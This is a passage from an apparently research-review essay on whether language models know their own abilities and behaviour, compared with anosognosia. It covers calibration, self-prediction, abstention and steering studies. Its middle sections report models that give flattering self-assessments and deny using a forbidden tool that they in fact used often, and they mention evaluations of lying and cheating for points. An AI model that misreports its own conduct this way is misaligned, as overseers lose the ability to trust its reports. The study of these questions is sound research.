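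The model's mean forecast was 0.617, but it solved only nine of the 87 problems, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved three of the 61 problems it rated below 0.7 and six of the 26 it rated 0.7 or above. A mathematician with time for only a few of these problems could reasonably start with the ones the model rated highest, but should not take the ratings as the actual chances of success.

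The way the model chose its problems accounts for some of the gap. A forecaster that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will keep many that it has overrated, even if its ratings are right on average. The same rule left out every problem with a low forecast, so the experiment can't show whether the model recognizes hopeless cases. On the other hand, the forecasts were for one or two working sessions and the campaign lasted almost three weeks, so the extra time should have raised the success rate. The AUROC rests on only nine successes, and some of those were linked problems solved by the same argument.

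Khaitan and colleagues also report that when forecasts went wrong, the model had often found a way to reduce a conjecture to a few remaining steps, which turned out to be the hard part. This happened with the problem it rated highest, at 90%. The model may have misjudged the mathematics rather than its own ability, whereas a paralyzed man who says he can lift a tray is wrong about himself, not about the tray's weight. A forecast of success depends on estimates of both the task and oneself, so you can't tell from a failed forecast alone which estimate was wrong.

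### How people compare

A model's overconfidence is hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compares volunteers with chatbots in three experiments that asked for forecasts. The participants identified hand-drawn sketches and answered questions about trivia and about an unnamed university, whose answers nobody could look up. They forecast their scores after a short practice round with feedback, then estimated them again at the end without having learned the results. Each cell in the table gives the average score, the forecast and the later estimate, in that order.

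| | 20 sketches | 22 trivia questions | 30 university questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4, 13.1, 12.9 | 11.5, 11.2, 9.7 | 15.5, 18.0, 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5, 13.2, 16.1 | 13.8, 17.1, 17.2 | 16.3, 22.7, 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9, 10.0, 14.4 | 9.8, 14.8, 16.5 | 16.7, 17.8, 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 16.2, 14.1, 15.1 | 19.3, 18.9, 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 13.2, 14.8, 13.7 | 14.1, 18.0, 17.5 |

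The people's forecasts were not consistently better than the chatbots'. In the university quiz, the people's forecasts were off by an average of 4.8 questions, compared with 1.1 for Sonnet's. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to become more overconfident after the task, but Haiku's estimates improved in both quizzes. The people's estimates did not improve on the trivia questions, where they ended up expecting to score below chance. These results are more mixed than Bittel's report that only the humans could adjust their expectations afterwards.

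Gemini's result on the sketches is the closest in these studies to denial of a disability. It expected to recognize ten of 20 sketches, recognized about one, and afterwards thought it had recognized 14. The practice round had shown it the right answers to five sketches, and at its usual success rate it probably got all five wrong. Yet its confidence ratings after each guess had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the people's 0.79. A model seems able to misjudge its overall ability badly and still tell its better guesses from its worse ones, although Gemini recognized so few sketches that its AUROC is imprecise.

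These were the free chatbots of 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have far greater abilities.

### Models that underrate themselves

Some models underrate themselves, which they should never do if training simply taught them to sound capable. Claude Sonnet forecast 14.1 correct trivia answers and gave 16.2. In the university quiz, its forecast was only a third of a question too low.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found a larger effect in judgments made after the work. They had models rebuild existing programs from scratch and then asked them to rate their work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low, and it gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself too high, giving ratings in the mid-90s to several runs that scored below 50%. Both models did the same kind of work and neither had seen the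 final tests, so the opposite errors must come from a difference between the models, probably in their training.

None of these cases is a denial of an ability, as when a model forecasts a 5% chance of success on a task it nearly always solves. A model that is overconfident by 13 points on average may still forecast far too low on a few tasks. The conjecture experiment could not have found such tasks because it excluded everything below 50%.

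### What a good ranking shows

A model that is overconfident but ranks its tasks well by difficulty has partial self-knowledge at most. Some of its success at ranking may not come from self-knowledge, because a model can rank tasks correctly just by recognizing which ones are hard for everybody. Some of the patients who compared drawings of one-handed and two-handed tasks could recognize which tasks were hard for everybody and were still wrong about themselves.

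Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to separate a model's knowledge of which tasks it will fail from its knowledge of which attempts at a given task will fail. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated its confidence at each step of text-based games and simulated shopping tasks. The AUROC was close to chance at first, between 0.46 and 0.58, and rose to between 0.68 and 0.85 after training that rewarded confidence for matching the final outcome. But in two of the three environments, a formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output did as well or better. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. From its first step, the trained model could identify the tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling which attempt at the same task would succeed.

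Forecasts of time support the same conclusion. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 how many minutes a programming task would take them. Both tended to answer about an hour and a half, whatever the task. Claude's runs lasted 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 finished in about 18 minutes, so its forecasts were wrong by a factor of four. The similar answers suggest that both models relied on a general idea of how long such jobs take. Claude happened to work at roughly the expected speed on these tasks.

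Models' ratings of themselves may also contain information that a question about confidence misses. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete tasks and then rate their confidence, their ability and the effort the task required, among other things. In most cases the ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, using the best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. This recalls the patients who judged their paralysis more accurately when they answered from the physiotherapist's point of view. But effort depends partly on the task, so the better predictions may again come from judging the task's difficulty.

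Models are worse at answering broad questions about their performance. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four older models descriptions of prediction problems, such as estimating a medical or financial outcome from a table of data, and asked how well they would do on the whole set of cases. The models' answers did not reliably predict their performance. This is a reason to distrust a model's general claim to be good at something, even if its forecasts for particular tasks are useful.

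These results do not show a dissociation, because a model's overconfidence and its AUROC are two summaries of the same forecasts. A patient might rate his ability to comb his hair at 9 out of 10 and his ability to tie a knot at 7, when his carer would say 6 and 1. He overrates himself on both but puts them in the right order. This would not show that he secretly knows about his paralysis, since he has given only one set of ratings, and it is partly right. In the worked example, subtracting 0.3 from every forecast removed the model's overconfidence without adding any knowledge about which tasks it would fail.

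The forecasting experiments meet the first condition for a dissociation, an independent measure of the deficit, better than most clinical studies do. They come close to meeting the second in cases such as the 88% forecast for a task that the model failed 32 times. But they lack another measure, taken on the same tasks, that tracks the deficit when the forecast does not. The patient's grip on the tea tray was informative because it conflicted with what the patient had just said.

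## Do models predict their own behaviour better than others do?

A model's accurate forecasts don't show that it knows anything about itself in particular, because some tasks are hard for everybody. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have an outsider make the same predictions. Most of these experiments concern behaviour in general, such as what a model would write or whether it would give in to a user who disagreed with it, and only a few concern what it can't do.

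### How the test works

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model can predict how often it abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. They ask it a set of chemistry questions, dispute each correct answer, and find that it gives in 30% of the time. In a new conversation, with no record of the first, they ask it how often it would give in on chemistry questions. They do the same for law, history and other subjects, and compare the predictions with the measured rates. The usual score is a correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the rates and 0 if the two are unrelated.

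Researchers then put the same questions to a predictor that has no access to the model, such as a different model. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that it will give in 30% of the time on chemistry questions. If most models give in about 30% of the time, a different model could have made the same prediction from general knowledge, so the correct prediction is not evidence of self-knowledge.

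*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. This looked like introspection, but a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could identify the temperature just as well. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the first model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so it was probably judging from the text.

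If a model predicts its own behaviour better than a well-informed outsider does, it has some privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. A model that only matches the outsider may still be right about itself, but it is no better a source. In anosognosia the outsider does much better, because a doctor who has seen that the patient's paralysed arm doesn't move knows more about it than the patient does.

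### Predicting the next few words

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models, for example, what the second character of their response would be if they had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model could give the response itself by completing the phrase and ignoring the rest of the question. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

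At first, the models were about as accurate at predicting their own behaviour as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour with the correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of prompt not included in the training.

The comparison used a second model fine-tuned on the first model's behavior, with the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so Llama's advantage did not come from greater ability. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. Extra training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

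Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its self-predictions would change too. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A stroke patient with anosognosia, by contrast, still describes his paralysed arm as if it worked. But the training had changed the model's choice of words rather than removed an ability, and the model still mispredicted most of the changed answers.

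The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself, working out what it would write and then reading off the second character. No outsider can do this without running the model, so it counts as privileged access. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that this self-simulation doesn't require the model to monitor its own processing. On their account, introspection in the strong sense needs internal representations of other internal representations, and a model can simulate its answer without having any.

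Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the question was about a long output, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when challenged, which was the task closest to predicting a weakness. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

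### Are models just similar to themselves?

A model may predict its own behaviour better than a very different model can simply because the other model is less like it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this idea on 21 open models, including some that differed from each other only in the random numbers their training started from.

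They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

- The direct preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model assigns to each sentence.
- The stated preference comes from asking which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2, and comparing the probabilities of those two answers. The researchers averaged over both orders of the sentences.

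A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no more closely than they matched a near-twin's, although a closer match would be expected if the model could access its own probabilities. In general, the more similar two models were, the better one's stated preferences matched the other's direct ones. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model had no advantage in matching itself. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave the same result.

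The two kinds of preference agreed only weakly even within one model, with correlations no higher than 0.25, although most models picked the grammatical sentence by either method. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about language are dissociated from the knowledge it uses to produce language. This dissociation does not involve a denied deficit, since both measures show fairly good knowledge of English grammar.

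Song and colleagues' result weakens the case made in *Looking Inward*, where the models predicting other models were very different from them. A model nearly identical to Llama, trained on the same examples, might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. But the experiments also used different kinds of questions. "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it correctly without using any knowledge of its own behaviour. Song and colleagues also did no fine-tuning, and the models in *Looking Inward* did poorly before fine-tuning too.

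*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. A model predicts itself well because it can use its own learned concepts, and a similar model can predict it well because its concepts are similar. Neither needs to be aware of its own processing.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find that models not fine-tuned for self-prediction generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a model's upcoming response and the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. However, they compared self-prediction with an average over other models, so similarity could explain this advantage too.

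### Nine tests of behavior

A deficit is usually a pattern across many situations. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" describes a rate of failure, which a model can't find out by simulating one short answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of such patterns in *Strangers to Themselves*.

The study used nine evaluations of behaviors such as caving in to a user, lying under pressure, cheating for points, discriminating between applicants, and answering exam questions correctly. Each evaluation had between 7 and 33 test conditions, such as academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model showed the behavior in each condition. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

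Blandfort and Pawar measured each rate from a limited number of samples, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. For each model and evaluation, they estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise allows, and dropped the cases in which it was too low. In those cases, a predictor could score poorly just because there was nothing stable to predict.

The researchers also asked each question in matched versions that differed only in whom the question was about. In one version a model predicted its own behavior, and in another that of "capable AI agents in general". They also averaged the other models' answers about themselves and used the average to predict the behavior of the model being tested. The table gives the mean correlation of each prediction with that model's measured behavior.

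| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items helped considerably, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between the two questions (0.24 and 0.28) could be due to chance.

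The 0.35 may make the other models' advantage look larger than it is, because averaging many predictions cancels out some of their errors. Comparing single models is fairer. Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of the others.

Seeing its own past record did not give a model an advantage either. When given its measured rates in some conditions, a model scored 0.19 at predicting its rates in the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 with the same record. The frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller ones at reporting on themselves from a description, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

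One result suggests that models may have some knowledge specific to their own behavior. After the researchers removed what the other models' behavior could already predict, self-predictions made from the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with what was left. Part of this correlation may come from reading the items carefully, which any model could do.

### Why ability is hard to test this way

The comparison can detect self-knowledge only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of measurable variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between that model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling.

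On the exam questions, the other models' average accuracy in each subject correlated at 0.83 with the accuracy of the model being tested. If the highest achievable correlation were 0.85, that average would leave 1 − (0.83/0.85)², or about 0.05, of the predictable variance unexplained. The paper's own estimate is about 0.04. Models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so a model that knew its weak subjects perfectly would have almost no advantage over an observer who knew only where models in general are weak. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether models know their own deficits of ability, which is the question that matters most for a comparison with anosognosia.

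The discrimination evaluation is a better test because about three quarters of the measurable variation is specific to the model. It measures whether changing an applicant's age, sex or race changes the model's decisions about loans, jobs and parole. Given the exact items, models predicted their own behavior at 0.26, and asking them about AI agents in general also gave 0.26. So the lack of a self-advantage does not arise just because the models behave alike.

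Other work on ability has the same problem of shared difficulty. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers were correct, and Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using the activations of three models as they read the question. Probes on another model's activations mostly did as well as probes on the model's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80% of the questions.

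When Ashuach and colleagues compared two models only on questions that exactly one of them got right, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's did. On mathematics they still had no advantage. This makes sense if knowing a fact depends on what a particular model has memorized, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text. At least for facts, then, a model contains some information about its own gaps that other models lack. The experiment did not test whether the model can report this information.

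### Training a model to know itself

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their own behavior by fine-tuning each one on its measured rates of answering yes to various kinds of questions. They then tested each model on kinds of questions left out of the training. The model had to predict how much more readily it affirmed a behavior when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its behavior rose from 0.46 before fine-tuning to 0.93 after.

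But the training also changed the behavior the models were predicting, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma. A model that memorizes its old record may therefore end up describing how it behaved before the training. The improvement was also narrow and didn't carry over consistently to the nine evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, and it again worked, raising Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of its next response from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between Llama's general self-reports and its behavior only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the next response is already partly present in the activations when the model predicts it, so training only has to connect it to the report, whereas a rate of behavior across hundreds of situations is not represented in any single computation. They did not examine any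 activations to test this hypothesis.

Training on more varied examples may transfer better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviors from ordinary prompts and tested what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior. The models' predictions improved even on prompts from a different source. Karvonen and colleagues do not attribute this to introspection, since a model could improve by learning what generally misleads models like it.

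### Evidence from self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage for self-knowledge by testing explanations instead of predictions. A model read a short description and made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would decide about a patient who differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

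The score is the share of the predictor's error that the explanation removes. If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the score is 30%. Across 18 models and seven datasets, scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues also substituted explanations from models of other families that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by between 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the explanation.

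This result is compatible with *Strangers to Themselves* because the studies were designed differently. Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one particular decision, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. A model explaining a decision has the case in its context, and may be able to use the same features that produced its answer. Most of the decisions were also harmless classifications, so the explanations were less likely to be skewed towards making the model look good. Explanations helped least on the one dataset of moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%.

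The choice of comparison models also favored the self-explanations. The other explanations always came from a different family of models, which excluded the nearly identical models that Song and colleagues considered the hardest test. A nearly identical model would probably weigh age and blood pressure in much the same way, so its explanation might have worked as well as the self-explanation.

Between 5 and 15% of self-explanations were worse than none, because they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

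### Flattering answers and denied paralysis

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, the one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations of harmful behavior, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than agents in general.

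The models understated their own harmful behavior most in an evaluation of whether an agent under pressure would use a forbidden tool. When asked how often they would use it, all of them answered never, though some used it often. When asked about agents in general, they gave answers that varied between situations and correlated at 0.26 with their own behavior, but were still far too low on average.

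This resembles the patients who judged another person's paralysis more accurately than their own. It also fits the idea that a model's report depends on more than what the model knows. Training rewards models for refusing to do harm, so a model that says "I would not" may be stating a policy rather than estimating its behavior. Making the behavior sound worse strengthened the denial. One Gemini model's estimates of how often it would cheat for points averaged 75%, but fell to 0% when the description made clear that cheating meant choosing an answer it believed to be wrong.

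A patient's correct answer about the examiner "in your present state" depends on his own useless arm, but a model's answer about AI agents in general need not draw on anything specific to that model. That answer is less biased than the model's answer about itself because the model happens to be a fairly typical AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar found no relation between the difference in a model's two answers and how its behaviour differed from that of other models.

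When the researchers asked six of the models about each other by name, the models also denied that any of the others would use the forbidden tool. Many patients with anosognosia, by contrast, deny only their own paralysis.

There is also no good evidence that the models were hiding something they knew. Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of the behaviour without a direct admission. On the four evaluations where they tried it, the estimates did not correlate with what the models did.

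## Do models' decisions reveal more than their stated confidence?

The forecasting experiments had no behavioral measure, like the patient's grip on the tray, to compare with the model's estimate. If the model can also decline tasks, its choices provide one.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues had each model act as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python problem. The model earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. It stated its chance of success and, in the same reply, accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could take its past failures into account.

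The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They ran all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

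GPT-4.1 kept its estimates high, went on accepting contracts, and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. But its average stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed well above 50%.

Sonnet's estimates implied that it would usually succeed, but its acceptance rate matched its real success rate. Sonnet did not get any better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, even though this match looks like implicit knowledge. It could already rank them somewhat better than chance, but it couldn't profit from the ranking while it accepted every offer. It made money from the same ranking once it started declining the contracts it rated lowest.

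### Caution or hidden knowledge?

Risk aversion alone can produce this gap. Suppose a lost dollar counts three times as much as a gained one in a model's choices. If the model's stated chance of success is p, accepting is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3, or 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

Suppose the model initially gives half of the contracts a 90% chance of success and the other half 80%, and accepts them all. After a few failures, it lowers every estimate by 10 points. The contracts now at 80% have an expected value of 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2, so it accepts them. Those now at 70% have an expected value of −0.2, so it declines them. Its average estimate has fallen only from 85% to 75%, but its acceptance rate has fallen from 100% to 50%. It still overrates itself by 25 points, and its decisions contain no information that its estimates lack.

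Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' choices fit this description. For each amount of money a model had when offered a contract, they found the stated chance that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds sorted nearly all the decisions correctly. This result is easy to get when a model accepts almost every contract, but it is informative for Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half.

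The thresholds also reveal how much a model's choices weigh gains and losses. At the threshold p_T, accepting and declining are equally good, so

p_T · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the money earned so far and u is the value that the model's choices place on it. With a threshold of 0.75, and u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −3, as in the example. Every model turned out to be risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the stated estimates, and that the estimates were the problem.

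Their method can't exclude one kind of hidden knowledge. If a model treated its own stated 75% as 50%, it would also accept only above 75%, and this would look like risk aversion in the calculation. Changing the stakes could separate the two explanations, but the experiment used only one set. If failure cost three dollars instead of one, the loss-averse model in the example would accept at 90%, while the model that subtracts 25 points would need a stated chance of 100%.

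Sonnet may also have declined more contracts because its instructions were to "be more judicious in the future" after accepting a contract and failing. And since it gave its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, it may have made the decision fit the estimate.

### A test that allows for caution

Knowledge about particular tasks would be easier to detect. Suppose a model says it has an 80% chance of completing each of two contracts, but accepts the one it can do and declines the one it can't. Risk aversion doesn't explain the difference, because a cautious model has the same reason to decline both.

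*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a general test. If a model's stated probability contains everything it uses to judge the outcome, then once that probability is known, the model's decision should not help predict the true outcome any further. The paper proves that this holds for a broad class of decision-makers, whatever their preferences and even if their choices are partly random. Models whose decisions do improve the prediction must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say", meaning that they used information their stated probabilities leave out.

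The test covered four medical diagnosis tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another it saw the same evidence and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information that the probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the others. For two of those others, the true improvement could have been zero.

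Some of that may be noise. If a model says 60% in one conversation and 75% in the next, a second answer of any sort will improve the prediction. The test was also about patients' illnesses, not the models' own failures. The same test could be run on the contracts, since Barkan and colleagues know which of the declined contracts were unsolvable. But a threshold on the stated estimate already accounts for nearly every decision, which leaves little for hidden knowledge to explain.

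### Admitting doubt and answering anyway

Models can also show the opposite mismatch. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If a model's confidence is c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so it should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, this threshold is about 91%.

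Even when the researchers raised the penalty to 100, the models answered almost every question. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 51%. The researchers applied the formula to its stated confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised its score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero, the score it would have earned by never answering. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

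These models expressed doubt but did not act on it, whereas the models offered contracts were risk-averse. The prompt wording may explain the difference, because the contract prompt told models to decline anything they were not confident about. How often a model declines is therefore weak evidence of what it knows.

The form of the report matters just as much, because a researcher could get opposite results by asking for confidence in numbers or in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain scenarios when it gave a number, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it answered in words. When its numbers are compared with its abstentions, the model looks like a patient who denies a deficit but acts as if aware of it, whereas when its words are used instead, its report seems better informed than its behavior.

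Using several measures reduces this risk. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of models' self-knowledge, asks a model the same question in five separate conversations. It records how many points the model bets, whether it skips the question, whether it prefers an easier one, whether it asks for a tool or a human reviewer, and how much it hedges. An index then shows whether the five measures identify the same questions as hard for that model.

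### Commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the report from the decision more cleanly. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled levels or from 0 to 100, before being told that it would have a further choice. Later it saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which replaced the answer with "I don't know".

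Each confidence measure can then predict two things, whether the answer was correct and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran defines the decision-truth gap as

AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness.

If a measure separates commitments from abstentions with an AUROC of 0.75, and right answers from wrong ones with 0.60, the gap is 0.15.

Four models each answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, giving eight combinations of model and question set. The gap for the labelled ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The median gap for token-probability confidence, taken from the probabilities of the option letters, was only 0.02. Token-probability confidence also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled ratings. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap in their ratings, with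 a median of 0.16. But in those models, token-probability confidence did not consistently predict correctness better than the ratings did, perhaps because a model that has already reasoned to an answer puts nearly all the probability on one letter.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a positive gap. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on ten questions, get nine right and commit to all ten. On ten others it might state 60%, get six right and abstain from all of them. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because six of the answers at 60% were right and one at 90% was wrong. The gap is therefore 0.30.

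To get around this, Kumaran removed the part of the labelled ratings that token-probability confidence could predict and tested the remainder. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. The ratings and decisions therefore share something that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Kumaran interprets it as a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer. It could also be an error in judging the answer that affects both the rating and the decision.

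In Kumaran's models, the report and the behavior mostly agree with each other, and both depart from the evidence. The models are therefore closer to the seven patients whose grip on the tray agreed with their denial than to the patients with implicit knowledge.

The other pattern also appears to a small extent. In every combination, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Kumaran then reversed the procedure, removing from token-probability confidence whatever the labelled ratings could predict. The remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the later decision (0.63), so the decisions reflected some evidence about the answer that the ratings had missed.

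Gemma 4's ratings on the numerical scale hid information that it could report on the labelled scale. On one set of questions, it rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time, yet it later withheld at least 6% of its answers, like a patient who insists that his arm is perfect and then refuses to use it. On the same questions, its ratings on the labelled scale did vary, and they helped predict which answers it would withhold.

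### Changing a model's confidence

The evidence so far shows that confidence and decisions are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change confidence directly. They first gave four models 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, then the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

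GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than a question's general difficulty or subject did. When that confidence was above about 77%, the model was more likely to answer than to abstain. But it was not very good at choosing which questions to skip. Its accuracy was 69% on the questions it chose to answer, compared with 64% when it had to answer all of them.

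The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations researchers can read and change. The researchers computed the difference between the model's average activations on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not. They then added this difference to its activations while it answered new questions, a method called activation steering. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 7.0% with steering in the confident direction, and 66.5% with steering in the opposite direction.

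This is strong evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers selected the confident and unconfident questions by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of the abstention option, so the difference they added may partly have been a tendency to pick option five. Their finding that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence has the same weakness, because they counted a change in the probability of abstaining as part of that shift.

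Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 partly addresses this problem. It derived the direction from high and low confidence ratings the model gave before anyone mentioned abstaining, and removed the part shared with token-probability confidence. Pushing the activations toward low confidence still made the model abstain more.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given level, and varied that level. GPT-4o abstained more often as the level rose, but was much more cautious than the instruction required. On questions where its token-probability confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer once the required level reached about 46%.

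A model can therefore use an internal signal to decide whether to answer. The comparison with anosognosia also depends on whether that signal contains knowledge that the model's reports leave out. In all four models, stated confidence and token-probability confidence each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other, so the decisions did not depend only on what the models said. But when the researchers searched Gemma 3's activations for further information about correctness, they found none that improved the prediction.

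### Games without a self-report

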